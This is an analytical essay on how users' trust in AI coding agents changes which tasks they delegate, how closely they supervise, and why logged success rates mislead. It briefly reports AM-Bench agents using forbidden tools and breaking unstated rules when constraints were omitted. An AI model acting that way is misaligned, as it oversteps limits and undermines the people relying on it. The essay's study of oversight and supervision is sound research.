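In the March edition, the longest-standing users were less likely than newer ones to give Claude an instruction and leave it to work alone. They more often worked through a task with it step by step. Time since signing up is therefore a poor proxy for trust. An experienced user may trust Claude to help with a difficult analysis but not to do it alone.

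### Explanations other than trust

Better models are the most obvious alternative explanation for the rise in difficulty. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 between the two periods in its staff study, and OpenAI improved the models behind Codex while Johnston and colleagues were collecting their data. But this explanation partly overlaps with growing trust. An engineer who gives an agent harder bugs after an upgrade has usually noticed the improvement or heard about it, so the better model changed the engineer's behaviour by changing their belief about the agent. The upgrades do rule out the simple explanation that people give the same agent harder work only because they have become used to it.

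Product improvements are a stronger alternative explanation, because they can change what people delegate without changing their opinion of the model. Codex gained desktop apps in 2026, and the share of its weekly users who used a skill, which is a reusable set of instructions, rose from 5.4% at the start of March to 26.6% in mid-June. A user might give Codex a longer job only because a skill now supplies background they once had to type out.

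In its June edition, Anthropic rated how much Claude decides for itself on a five-point scale. Claude Code sessions scored an average of 0.37 points higher than conversations in the chat product and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. The gap was still 0.26 points among conversations served by Sonnet models. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. That seems plausible, although people who want to delegate a whole job may choose Claude Code for that reason. The scale also doesn't measure how hard the task was.

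Some of the increase comes from new users. The number of people using Codex each week grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026. If individual accounts grew at about that rate, people already active in January made up less than a fifth of users by June. Even if every one of them had sent an eight-hour request in May, they would account for at most about 20 of the 25.6 percentage points, so at least some newcomers must have sent one within a few months of starting. Many newcomers weren't programmers, and someone who can't program may well begin by asking for a complete app. Much of the increase could therefore have happened without any individual user coming to trust Codex more.

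On Claude.ai, newcomers pushed the average the other way, so we can't assume that early adopters always bring the hardest work. For Claude Code, the effect of newcomers is unknown. The 400,000 sessions came from about 235,000 people, an average of fewer than two each, which is far too few to show how a typical person's tasks changed over seven months.

Experience can also look more important than it is because dissatisfied users leave. If 100 people sign up, half with hard tasks and half with easy ones, and half of those with easy tasks leave within a year, two-thirds of the remaining users will have hard tasks, even though nobody has changed what they ask for. Anthropic acknowledges this problem in its March edition, since it can't see the people who joined a year earlier and then stopped using Claude. The bias could also run the other way, because AI systems tend to fail more often on harder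 tasks, so the people with the hardest tasks may be the most likely to give up. That would hide a real tendency for users to bring harder work as they gain experience.

Anthropic's staff study is less exposed to these last two problems because it covers one company's workforce, but it doesn't avoid them. Anthropic reports proportions of transcripts rather than changes for each person, and acknowledges that the shift in tasks could reflect changes in how teams adopted Claude Code. If the engineers who used it in February were mostly enthusiasts trying it on small jobs, and whole teams were using it for their main projects by August, task complexity would rise even if no individual's trust had grown.

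### Following the same users over time

Tracking each person from the day they join would remove much of the uncertainty about who comes and goes. It wouldn't, on its own, separate experience from improvements in the models and products. A simple equation shows why:

difficulty = a · experience + b · date + c · sign-up date

Here a is the effect of another year of experience, b is the effect of a year's improvement in models and products, and c is the difference between people who join in one year and people who joined the year before. Experience is the current date minus the sign-up date, so these last three quantities aren't independent. Anthropic's March comparison keeps the current date fixed, so it estimates a − c. If later users bring simpler work, c is negative and the comparison exaggerates the effect of experience.

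Following the same people eliminates c, because a person's sign-up date never changes. But each passing year adds a year to both their experience and the date, so their records give only a + b. To separate the two, researchers would also need to look at when changes happen. If a new model reaches everyone on the same day and both old and new users immediately bring harder tasks, the model is probably the cause. If difficulty rises steadily between releases, and faster for recent joiners than for veterans, that would suggest people were learning to trust the system or to use it.

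Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. According to a Korean summary of the study, PyTorchKR's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), the researchers compared 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who didn't, and the adopters added much more code afterwards. The engineers didn't adopt agents at random times, so some may have started using them just as they began projects that needed a lot of code. More importantly, the amount of code doesn't measure how hard the tasks were, since an engineer could produce far more of it by giving an agent many routine jobs.

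The most useful study would combine this kind of follow-up with Anthropic's survey. Researchers could ask the same people every few months what they expect Claude to do successfully, then check whether those whose expectations rose went on to give it harder tasks. They would also need to rate the difficulty of each request without seeing Claude's answer, because a more productive model could make the same request look harder. Even then, something else, such as a move to a more ambitious project, could have changed both a person's expectations and their work.

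Anthropic wrote in March that, over time, it would be able to separate learning from differences between groups of users more cleanly. As of mid-November 2026, Anthropic's Economic Index page still listed its last update as 26 June. Outside researchers can't see individual users' histories, so they would need a company's help to do this work. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies of Claude usage. Anthropic collected the data and shared only aggregate results with them. It has invited other researchers to express interest in working with it.

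## Vaguer instructions and lighter supervision

Someone who comes to trust a coding agent may check its work less closely or explain tasks to it less fully. Usage records give fairly good evidence that experienced users approve fewer of an agent's actions one by one. The evidence that they write vaguer instructions is much weaker, and some evidence suggests the opposite.

### Approving fewer actions

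By default, Claude Code asks users to approve each action, such as editing a file or running a command, but they can choose to approve everything automatically. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between Claude starting and stopping), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

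In Anthropic's interpretation, people move from approving an agent's actions to monitoring them. An engineer might approve every edit the first time an agent fixes a bug. A few months later, they might watch the test results while the agent edits freely, and step in only if it starts rewriting the wrong file.

The figures fit this account but have other possible explanations. Because manual approval is the default, some of the change may come from people discovering that they can turn it off. Turning it off could also raise the interruption rate without anyone paying more attention, because users who approve each action can refuse a bad edit instead of interrupting. Anthropic adds that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. Only about 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or correct Claude, while 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck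 or doing too much. If those shares were the same at every level of experience, users would be interrupting to supply context or correct Claude in about 3% of turns, up from 1.6%.

The most experienced users in these data are also unusually heavy users. Anthropic included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025 and published the study five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. They may have wanted more automation from the start.

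On Anthropic's API, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Claude judged human involvement from the transcripts and sometimes reported it where there was none, so Anthropic treats the figures as upper bounds. The gap may not come from trust, because approving every step of a long job is impractical. Even a wary user would probably approve a smaller share of the steps in writing a compiler than in editing one line.

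Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have been watching just as closely in December but intervening less because Claude made fewer mistakes.

Product design also affects how often people manually approve actions. The code editor Cursor offers a mode in which a classifier reviews risky actions by its built-in agent. When the classifier blocks one, the agent can often find a safer way to continue without asking the user. Only about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user. Someone who switches to this mode will manually approve far fewer actions, even if their opinion of the agent hasn't changed.

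In Claude's chat product, by contrast, Anthropic found that long-time users handed over whole tasks less often than newer ones. This finding and the Claude Code figures can both be true, because a person can let an agent run without approving each step and still ask for several rounds of changes afterwards. Also, if the programmers who moved to Claude Code were mostly those who liked to hand over whole tasks, the experienced users who stayed with the chat product would look more hands-on.

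### Monitoring or inattention

Logs record when a user interrupts an agent, but not when a user watches closely and finds nothing wrong. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 57% reported watching the agent's output and intervening when needed. The most common reason for intervening was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction.

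In the same survey, 64% of respondents often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, and 21% did so when an agent asked to read passwords or other sensitive files. Among developers who carefully checked most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved actions without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and Wu and colleagues found no sign that they compensated with other safeguards. The correlations were modest, and the data were self-reported. Even so, the survey suggests that approving an action by hand often involves little checking. A user who switches to automatic approval may therefore give up less supervision than the Claude Code figures suggest.

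Conversations between users and agents are another way to measure supervision. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in about 46%, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. Together, interruptions and pushback occurred in about half of turns.

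These rates were fairly stable from January to September 2026, even as *vibe coding* became more common. Baumann and colleagues use that term for sessions in which an agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code, and the share of such sessions rose from under 20% to over 50%. Users pushed back about as often in these sessions as in others, which is evidence against the idea that people stop checking once an agent writes nearly all the code.

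But how often users push back depends on both how often the agent makes mistakes and how often users notice them. If an agent makes a mistake in 50% of turns and its user notices 92% of them, the user will push back in 46% of turns. If the agent makes a mistake in 77% of turns and the user notices only 60% of them, the user will still push back in about 46% of turns. The rate of pushback could therefore stay stable even if users were paying less attention, as long as they were also giving agents harder work.

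### Whether instructions become vaguer

In its study of 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that users made about 70% of planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as done, but only about 20% of execution decisions, such as which files to change. For the payment fault, an engineer might state the goal clearly, that the shop must never charge a customer twice, and leave most of the method to the agent.

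Each prompt from an expert led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Claude rated people as experts partly because they gave precise directions, so the higher number may not mean that experts write loose instructions and let Claude work out the rest. The ratings also can't show whether expertise leads people to write better instructions, because experts are more precise partly by definition.

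Much of the gap in actions also comes from differences in the work. After Anthropic accounted for the kind of work, its value, the model and several other factors, each step up the five-point expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions. That compounds to about 41% over four steps, compared with the unadjusted gap of 140% between five actions and 12. A long run of actions also doesn't show that a prompt was vague. Claude took about 16 actions per prompt when it made most of the planning decisions, not far above the 12 for experts.

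*Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025) avoids circularity by measuring developers' experience separately from their prompts. Developers who had used Cursor before included expert knowledge in 81% of their requests for code changes. Developers who had recently made more than 10 changes to the code base included it in 70%, compared with 48% for other participants. Developers also included it more often when asking for a revision (65%) than when first asking for a change (49%). A brief first request may therefore be a poor indication of how much a developer eventually tells the agent.

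The best experimental evidence comes from image generation. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked 1,893 people to reproduce a target image in at least ten attempts. They randomly assigned each person an image generator without revealing which one. People using DALL-E 3 wrote prompts 24% longer than people using the weaker DALL-E 2, and the gap widened with successive attempts. The extra words seem to have added detail, since nouns and adjectives made up about the same share of the prompts in both groups. About half of DALL-E 3's advantage came from these better prompts and half from the model itself.

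People given a better system therefore wrote fuller instructions. But their task was to copy a picture, so every detail mattered, and they could win an $8 bonus for a close match. An engineer who would accept any working fix has less reason to write such full instructions.

Jahani and colleagues also propose a simple model of how much effort people put into a prompt:

quality = 1 − e^(−θsx)

Here θ is the system's capacity, s is the user's skill and x is the effort spent on the prompt. If each unit of effort costs k, the effort that gives the best balance of quality and cost is:

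x = ln(θs / k) / (θs)

They state that this effort rises as the system improves, but under the formula it rises only up to a point. Effort peaks when θs is about 2.7 times k, where quality is 63% of perfect, and then falls. For example, if s is 1 and k is 0.1, the best effort rises from 3.5 to 3.7 as θ goes from 0.2 to 0.27. It falls to 2.3 by the time θ reaches 1, where quality is 90% of perfect. People might therefore explain more to a mediocre system as it improves, then less as it becomes very good. The experiment found only the rise, so the fall remains a prediction.

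### Short and unclear instructions

A short instruction isn't necessarily vague. "Do the same for refunds" may be all an agent needs if it has just fixed the payment fault and can still see that conversation. An engineer who keeps standing instructions in a project file can also write shorter prompts without leaving anything out. A long prompt can still be vague if it complains about angry customers but never mentions what the checkout is supposed to do.

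Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026), in *RealSWE*, examined 718 opening requests from SWE-chat and found that 88% contained little beyond a description of the problem or the desired feature, compared with 7% of tasks in two widely used coding benchmarks. They then rewrote 381 benchmark tasks in the style of real requests, without changing the required solution. Across seven models, the average solve rate was 6.4 percentage points lower on the rewritten tasks than on the originals.

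Casual wording on its own made no reliable difference. In bug-fixing tests with four of the models, removing the steps to reproduce the fault and the software environment details had no consistent effect either. But removing the description of what the program should do lowered success by about 8 points. That description also helped more than miscellaneous background did, so a prompt's length is a poor measure of how well it specifies a task.

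These results may not hold for the strongest models, which Kim and colleagues didn't test. Their agents also received a single message and couldn't ask questions, whereas real users often add information later.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, left out more. They wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks and ran them with five models. With full instructions, agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs. The other six versions made the goal, the context or the constraints ambiguous or left them out:

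| Information affected | Success when ambiguous | Success when missing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| Context | 27.8% | 19.4% |
| Constraints | 33.7% | 0.0% |

Without the constraints, agents still completed the work in 77.5% of runs, about as often as with full instructions, but every completed run broke a rule the agent hadn't been given. The test was harsh because Huang and colleagues gave the agents access to forbidden tools. Still, an engineer could similarly forget to tell the agent not to change the database. The checkout would work, and the log would probably show a success.

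Agents could fill such gaps by asking questions. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) reports that interaction with the user improved performance on underspecified coding tasks by up to 74%, but that models struggled to recognise when an instruction was incomplete. In SWE-chat, Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Questions also help less with missing constraints than with missing goals, because an agent has little reason to ask about a rule when nothing suggests that it exists. Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers to the questions agents asked would have raised success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only to 3.2% when constraints were missing.

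Leaving out important information clearly lowers success, but these benchmarks can't show whether trust leads people to leave it out. A study that followed the same users over time could show this if it also rated how complete their requests were, counting any earlier messages and project files the agent could see as part of the request.

### How supervision changes the record

Lighter supervision can make an agent's record look better while its work gets worse. Suppose the software team gives an agent 100 bugs, and its first attempt fails on 20 of them. Under close supervision, engineers repair 10 of these failures along the way and notice 9 of the other 10. Under light supervision, they repair 4 and notice 8 of the other 16. The team then records one fewer failure, even though six more bugs remain unfixed.

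| Out of 100 bugs | Close supervision | Light supervision |
|---|---|---|
| First attempts that fail | 20 | 20 |
| Failures that engineers repair | 10 | 4 |
| Failures that remain | 10 | 16 |
| Failures in the log | 9 | 8 |

The failure rate in the log falls from 9% to 8%, while the true rate rises from 10% to 16%. A manager who reads only the log might conclude that the agent needs even less supervision.

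The general formula is:

recorded failure rate = f · (1 − r) · n

Here f is the share of first attempts that fail, r is the share of those failures that people repair, and n is the share of the remaining failures that they notice. Lighter supervision can raise the recorded failure rate because people repair less, or lower it because they notice less. If the engineers who supervised lightly noticed more than about 56% of the remaining failures, the log would contain more failures than it did under close supervision. Automated tests can help keep n high when people pay less attention, but only 38% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey relied on tests to review an agent's code.

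Something similar may be happening in SWE-chat. In vibe-coding sessions, where the agent wrote almost all the code, 65.0% of its lines ended up in the committed code, compared with 55.9% when the human and the agent both contributed. But an automated security scanner found 0.47 new weaknesses per 1,000 lines in the vibe-coded changes and only 0.15 in the shared ones. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that users may have kept more of the agent's code because it suited the task better or because they checked it less. The projects also differed, so lighter supervision may not explain the whole gap in security. Some failures are missing from the dataset because it excludes sessions in which the user abandoned all of the agent's work.

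A team can estimate how many of the fixes it logged as successful were actually bad by having an engineer recheck a random sample of them. In the example, about 1% of those fixes would turn out to be bad under close supervision, and about 9% under light supervision.

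## Why success rates mislead when trust decides the tasks

Even if the log contained no mistakes, its success rates could mislead, because each agent's rate depends on which bugs the team gave it. A small mathematical model with invented numbers illustrates how large this effect can be and in which direction it runs.

### A threshold model

Suppose a system of ability a attempts a task of difficulty d. Its chance of success is:

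p = 1 / (1 + e^(d − a))

Here e is about 2.718, and a and d are on the same scale. When a and d are equal, the system succeeds half the time. A system of ability 2 succeeds 88% of the time at difficulty 0, 50% at difficulty 2 and 12% at difficulty 4. METR's time-horizon curve has the same shape, but uses the logarithm of the task's length for d and the logarithm of the time horizon for a.

Users don't know a, so let b be the ability they believe the system has, and suppose they delegate a task when they think the chance of success is at least c. Putting b in place of a, setting the chance equal to c and solving for d gives the hardest task they will hand over:

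hardest delegated task = b − ln(c / (1 − c))

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If c is 0.5, the logarithm is zero and users hand over every task up to difficulty b. If c is 0.9, the logarithm is about 2.2, so users who believe the system's ability is 4 stop at difficulty 1.8. The two parts of trust correspond to b and c. The bank and the hobbyist in the earlier example agree on b, but the bank sets a higher c.

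Economists have proposed similar rules. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), users who can tell how reliable an AI is at each task benefit from using it wherever its expected error stays below a limit. The limit is stricter when mistakes do more harm or answers are hard to check. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), workers delegate when they expect to gain from it. In a version that adds a cost of fitting AI into part of a job, they hand over part of a task when the gain is small and all of it when the gain is large. This barely changes the overall pattern, so a sharp cutoff is probably a harmless simplification.

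### Equal rates from unequal systems

Suppose a team has the same number of tasks at every level of difficulty, sets c at 0.5 and knows each system's ability. System A has ability 2 and system B has ability 4. The team gives A everything it trusts A to do, which is the tasks from 0 to 2, and saves B for the tasks from 2 to 4. If L is the easiest task a system receives and H the hardest, its average success rate is:

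average = [ln(1 + e^(a − L)) − ln(1 + e^(a − H))] / (H − L)

For A this is (2.127 − 0.693) / 2, or 71.7%. B gets exactly the same result, because its tasks are just as hard relative to its ability. The formula also gives the rates the systems would have had on each other's tasks:

| | Tasks from 0 to 2 | Tasks from 2 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 71.7% (in the log) | 28.3% |
| System B | 94.6% | 71.7% (in the log) |

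B is far better on both sets of tasks, but the log contains only the two equal figures.

If users overestimate B's ability at 5, they give it tasks of difficulty 2 to 5, and its success rate falls to 60.5%. A manager might then replace B with A, which would succeed on barely a quarter of the tasks of difficulty 2 to 4.

The result also depends on how the team divides the work. If B gets all the tasks from difficulty 0 to 4, including the easy ones, it scores 83.1% and looks better than A, though by less than it should.

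Real conversations can show a similar reversal. In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had language models rate about 21,000 ChatGPT conversations for task complexity, signs of failure and the user's fluency, meaning how skilfully the person worked with the AI. On a five-point scale, task complexity averaged 3.1 for the most fluent users and 1.5 for the least fluent. At least one sign of failure appeared in 64% of the most fluent users' conversations and 24% of the least fluent users'. But once the researchers accounted for complexity, conversation length and subject, more fluent users had more success.

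Harder tasks explain only part of that gap. Fluent users also complained more when the AI went wrong, which made its failures easier to detect. Among the most fluent users, 59% of failures were visible, compared with 12% among the least fluent. The adjusted result is also open to doubt, because the judge rated fluency from the same conversations, and users can show skill at correcting mistakes only if the AI makes some. Failures may also make conversations longer, so adjusting for length could make fluent users look more successful than they were. Fluency is not the same as trust, but the study shows how people who get more out of an AI can have a lower success rate.

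### Splitting a gap into ability and task mix

In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for comparing death rates in populations of different ages. One town may have more deaths than another because people of the same age die more often there, or because more of its residents are old. *Kitagawa's decomposition* splits the difference between two rates into these two parts. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, give the formula, which for two AI systems becomes:

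part due to success rates = sum over bands of (average share of tasks) · (B's rate − A's rate)

part due to task mix = sum over bands of (average success rate) · (B's share − A's share)

A band is a range of difficulty, and the averages are over the two systems. The example has two bands. All of A's tasks are in the easy band and all of B's are in the hard one, so the average share of tasks in each band is one half. B's success rate is 22.9 points higher than A's in the easy band and 43.4 points higher in the hard band. Weighting each difference by one half gives a total of 33.1 points in B's favour, all of it due to ability because nothing else differs in the example.

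For the task-mix part, the average success rate is 83.1% in the easy band and 50.0% in the hard one. Moving all the work from the easy band to the hard one therefore lowers B's success rate by 33.1 points. This cancels the other part, which is +33.1 points, so the log shows no gap.

The figure of 33.1 depends partly on the choice to average B's advantage across two sets of tasks. That advantage is 22.9 points on the tasks A received and 43.4 on the tasks B received, and either figure can be correct, depending on the question. Kitagawa's three-part version, with A as the starting point, gives +22.9 for ability, −43.4 for task mix and +20.5 for their interaction, which arises because B's advantage is larger on hard tasks. A manager deciding whether to move A's present work to B needs the 22.9-point figure.

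Oaxaca and Sierminska point out that the decomposition needs only rates and shares, not individual records, so an AI company could publish its results by difficulty band without releasing any conversations. But the decomposition requires all four success rates in the table, and the team's log has only two. A team that never gives A a hard bug has to guess how A would have done on one. Jahani and colleagues could fill every cell in their comparison of image generators because they ran each group's prompts on both systems.

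Even a complete table doesn't explain why one system does better within a band. *The changing epidemiology of infection-associated mortality in Alzheimer’s disease*, which applies the method to differences in deaths between women and men in the United States, describes the split as arithmetic that doesn't identify a mechanism. With real coding agents, the part attributed to success rates would also include the effects of any difference in how fully engineers explained the bugs or how closely they supervised the work.

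### Tasks that no system receives

The model also shows how far success rates rise when users withhold tasks they expect a system to fail. Suppose the full backlog runs from difficulty 0 to 8, and two teams, one using system A and the other system B, each assign their system every task up to its cutoff. A's team records a success rate of 71.7%, but A would complete only 26.6% of the whole backlog. B's team records 83.1%, but B would complete 50.0%. Both recorded rates greatly overstate success on the whole backlog, and they make the gap between the systems look like 11 percentage points when it is 23.

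The economist James Heckman spent much of his career on a similar problem with wages. Econlib's *James J. Heckman* explains that wage data leave out men who don't work, many of whom would have earned little. Working men's wages therefore overstate what the others could earn.

Hiding failures and hiding a system's superiority may seem to call for two separate explanations, but both follow from the same cutoff. Tasks above it never enter the record, which raises the success rate. More trust moves the cutoff up and lets some of those tasks in, which lowers the rate again. The table shows system B, whose ability is 4 throughout, with c at 0.5:

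| Ability users believe B has | Tasks B receives | B's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 to 3 | 90.2% |
| 4 | 0 to 4 | 83.1% |
| 5 | 0 to 5 | 74.1% |
| 8 | 0 to 8 | 50.0% |

B's success rate is highest when users underrate it, and caution raises the rate in the same way. If users know that B's ability is 4 but insist on a 90% chance of success, they give B only tasks of difficulty up to 1.8, and it succeeds at 95.2% of them. A cautious bank could therefore have a higher success rate with an agent than a hobbyist does, without using it more skilfully.

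In Gans's model, an AI's knowledge is like a bridge with equal numbers of 2-metre and 8-metre spans, where longer spans are more dangerous. The average span is 5 metres. Someone who walks across without looking spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average they experience is 6.8 metres. Someone who can see the supports crosses only the 2-metre spans. Real use can therefore look worse than the plain average for people who can't tell where the AI is weak, and better for people who can. Withholding tasks can improve an AI's record only if users know something about its weaknesses.

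A test for discrimination could also help detect when people underrate an AI system. In lending, if borrowers from one group repay more often than others, the bank may be holding that group to a stricter standard. But *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) shows why repayment rates alone can't establish this. In its example, a bank lends to everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, yet 71% of borrowers in one group repay and 64% in the other, because the first group has more applicants well above the cutoff. This is the problem of *infra-marginality*. A success rate depends on all the cases above the cutoff, but only the cases at the cutoff show what standard was applied.

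Their remedy is to compare approval rates as well. A group with a lower approval rate and a higher repayment rate must face a stricter standard, provided that its share of applicants only rises or only falls as the chance of repayment rises. Suppose two AI systems both have ability 4, but users believe that one has only 3. The underrated system receives 37.5% of the backlog and succeeds at 90.2% of those tasks, while the other receives 50% and succeeds at 83.1%. The underrated system's smaller share and higher success rate together show that users hold it to a stricter standard.

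*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) constructs a case in which police search drivers from one group when the chance of guilt is at least 25%, and drivers from another when it is at least 30%. The lower threshold is harsher on the first group, yet the search rates and success rates both make police look more lenient toward it. Teams would also need to count the tasks they considered giving to an agent but kept for themselves, which agents' logs don't record.

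### Self-selection in economics

In 1951 the economist A. D. Roy asked which workers would choose fishing, which would choose hunting, and how those choices would affect earnings. *Comparative Advantage, Self-Selection, and the Roy Model* (Autor, 2026) explains that workers in Roy's model choose according to comparative advantage, which is how much better they are at one trade than the other. The best hunter in the village may fish if fishing pays them more. So the average earnings of people who hunt generally differ from what the average villager would earn by hunting.

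In the AI example, tasks correspond to workers and systems to trades. B is better than A at every task, but if B is expensive or available for only half the work, the team should use it where it adds most. The team solves 71.7% of all tasks if it gives B the hard half, and 61.4% if it gives B the easy half. A well-managed team would therefore produce the misleading pair of equal success rates without anyone making a mistake.

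If the team instead assigned all tasks from 0 to 4 at random, A would score 50.0% and B 83.1%. Sorting removes this 33-point gap. Honore and Heckman (1990) prove a loosely related result in *The Empirical Content of the Roy Model*: earnings are less unequal when workers follow comparative advantage than when they are assigned to sectors at random. Their result concerns individual earnings rather than sector averages, and it relies on assumptions about how skills vary.

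Autor applies Roy's model to Chandra and Staiger's 2007 study of American heart-attack patients. Regions that used more surgery and other intensive treatment had no better survival overall. Yet the estimated benefit to the patients who received it was larger in those regions, at about 26 percentage points of one-year survival compared with 9 elsewhere. The additional patients whom hospitals there treated intensively were less suitable than the average patient who received the treatment, and more often over 80. A team that gives an agent harder bugs is similarly extending its use to less suitable cases. The parallel is incomplete because those regions also seem to have been worse at treating patients with drugs, which lowered survival among people who didn't need surgery.

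### How a rate can stay flat while ability grows

In the feedback loop between results and trust, each improvement brings a system harder tasks, which pull its success rate back down. Suppose users always give a system the two levels of difficulty just below their cutoff, perhaps because cheaper tools take over the easiest work. The system improves twice, and each time users need one quarter to notice:

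| Quarter | Ability | Believed ability | Tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 to 2 | 71.7% |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 to 2 | 86.8% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 to 3 | 71.7% |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 to 3 | 86.8% |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 to 4 | 71.7% |

The success rate ends where it began, although the system would now succeed at 94.6% of its original tasks. If users overestimated its ability as 5 in the fifth quarter, the rate would drop to 50%.

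Some exams are designed so that strong and weak candidates can both get about half the questions right. NCSBN (2021), the organisation behind the licensing exams for nurses in the United States, describes computerised tests that choose each question so that the candidate has about an even chance of answering it correctly. Abler candidates therefore get harder questions, and the examiners judge ability from the difficulty of the questions. On a paper exam, as NCSBN's *NCLEX Core Values* notes, everyone answers the same questions, so the percentage correct does indicate ability. AI users also give harder tasks to better systems, but nobody has measured the difficulty of those tasks in advance.

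The success rate can rise with ability, rather than stay flat, if users add harder tasks but keep the easy ones. In that case, when trust is correct, the rate rises from 71.7% at ability 2 to 83.1% at ability 4. Easy requests may also stay in the record as follow-ups to harder ones. Johnston and colleagues found that Codex users make their most complicated requests near the start of a session, so a success rate counted by request would include many simpler follow-ups.

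*Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) measures how often software projects accept the changes that agents propose. The acceptance rate for the agent Devin rose from about 60% to 80% over the period studied, while the other agents showed no consistent improvement. Acceptance also varied by type of work, averaging 84% for routine chores and 55% for changes meant to make a program faster. An agent that moved from chores to speed improvements could therefore see its acceptance rate fall by almost 30 percentage points without getting any worse. These figures are compatible with the feedback loop, but they don't show that it was operating. The other agents may not have improved much, and maintainers may have become stricter.

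### When the model would be wrong

The threshold model assumes that people choose which tasks to give a system by how likely they think it is to succeed. If they instead use whichever system their software offers by default, or keep the one they started with, their beliefs about a system would have little effect on the tasks it receives. Well-publicised good results would then not change the difficulty of its tasks, and a raw comparison of success rates might be fairly accurate.

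Assigning tasks by cost could reverse the bias. If a company pays for B by the amount of text it processes, the company may give B only short, easy jobs and give A the long ones. B would then score 94.6% and A 28.3%, a gap twice as large as under random assignment.

Teams can check the rule by looking at the hardest tasks they hand over. If users judge a system's abilities correctly and c is 0.5, the system should succeed at about half the tasks at the cutoff, even though its average success rate is much higher. If an agent succeeds at 95% of its hardest tasks, its users are very cautious, underrating it, or choosing tasks for some other reason.

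The model's other large assumption is that one number describes how hard a task is for every system. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) gives this some support by finding that features of a coding task can predict whether agents will succeed. But some of those features come from the correct fix, which an engineer doesn't have when deciding whether to delegate. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) describes 12 bugs that none of 19 agents fixed, even though human annotators had labelled them as easy and they needed only a few changes to one file.

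Which tasks are hard also depends on the system. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), a set of 100 workplace tasks, task difficulty explained 24.2% of the variation in success, the system's overall strength explained 18.3%, and the particular pairing of system and task explained 36.5%. The rest was random variation between runs. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark, the scores of the two leading systems correlated at only 0.42 across tasks. Their scores differed by at least 40 points on 14 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 did better on eight of them and GPT-6 Astra on six.

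How much this weakens the masking effect depends on what users know. If they sort tasks by a kind of difficulty unrelated to where the systems fail, they are in effect assigning tasks at random, and the success rates show the better system's full lead. In Dreyfuss and Raux's study, for example, ChatGPT did no worse on problems that people find hard, so giving it more of them would hardly have changed its success rate. Users who know each system's strengths would instead send each one the tasks it does best, and both systems would score higher than on a random sample of the work.

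## What AI companies' usage statistics show after adjusting for the task

A company can adjust for the tasks people choose only if it knows how hard each task was and whether the AI succeeded. Anthropic has Claude rate both from private conversations and publishes only totals. It has used these totals to compare Claude's success on short and long tasks, with new and long-standing users, and with novices and experts. None of the three comparisons accounts for differences in difficulty between tasks of the same kind.

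### How conversations become statistics

For the January 2026 *Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) sampled a million Claude.ai conversations and a million API records, all from one week in November 2025. Claude rated each one for schooling, autonomy, success and the time a human would need, and matched it to a task in O*NET, the US government's catalogue of the work done in each occupation.

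An engineer's long conversation about the payment fault might become a single row: correcting software errors, six hours, 14 years of schooling, autonomy 4 out of 5, success. The system adds up the rows and drops small groups to protect privacy. It keeps a combination such as one task in one country only if it includes at least 15 conversations from five accounts. Claude also finds and names clusters of similar requests, and the system keeps a cluster only if it includes at least 500 conversations from 250 accounts.

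On Claude.ai, the average task would have taken a person 3.1 hours, and Claude rated 67% of conversations as successful. On the API, the average task would have taken 1.7 hours, and Claude rated 49% as successful. However, an API record is a single prompt and response, sometimes from the middle of a longer session. If an agent is still searching for a fault in that record, Claude may rate it as a failure even though the agent fixes the fault later in the session. This could explain part of the 18-point gap in success rates.

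### How reliable the ratings are

Appel and colleagues checked most of the new ratings by comparing Claude's answers with a human researcher's on a small set of Claude.ai transcripts. Users had given Anthropic permission to read these transcripts by leaving feedback. For the API, the team used internal and synthetic data. They revised or dropped questions that worked badly, and found that a simple question about success matched human ratings better than a detailed one.

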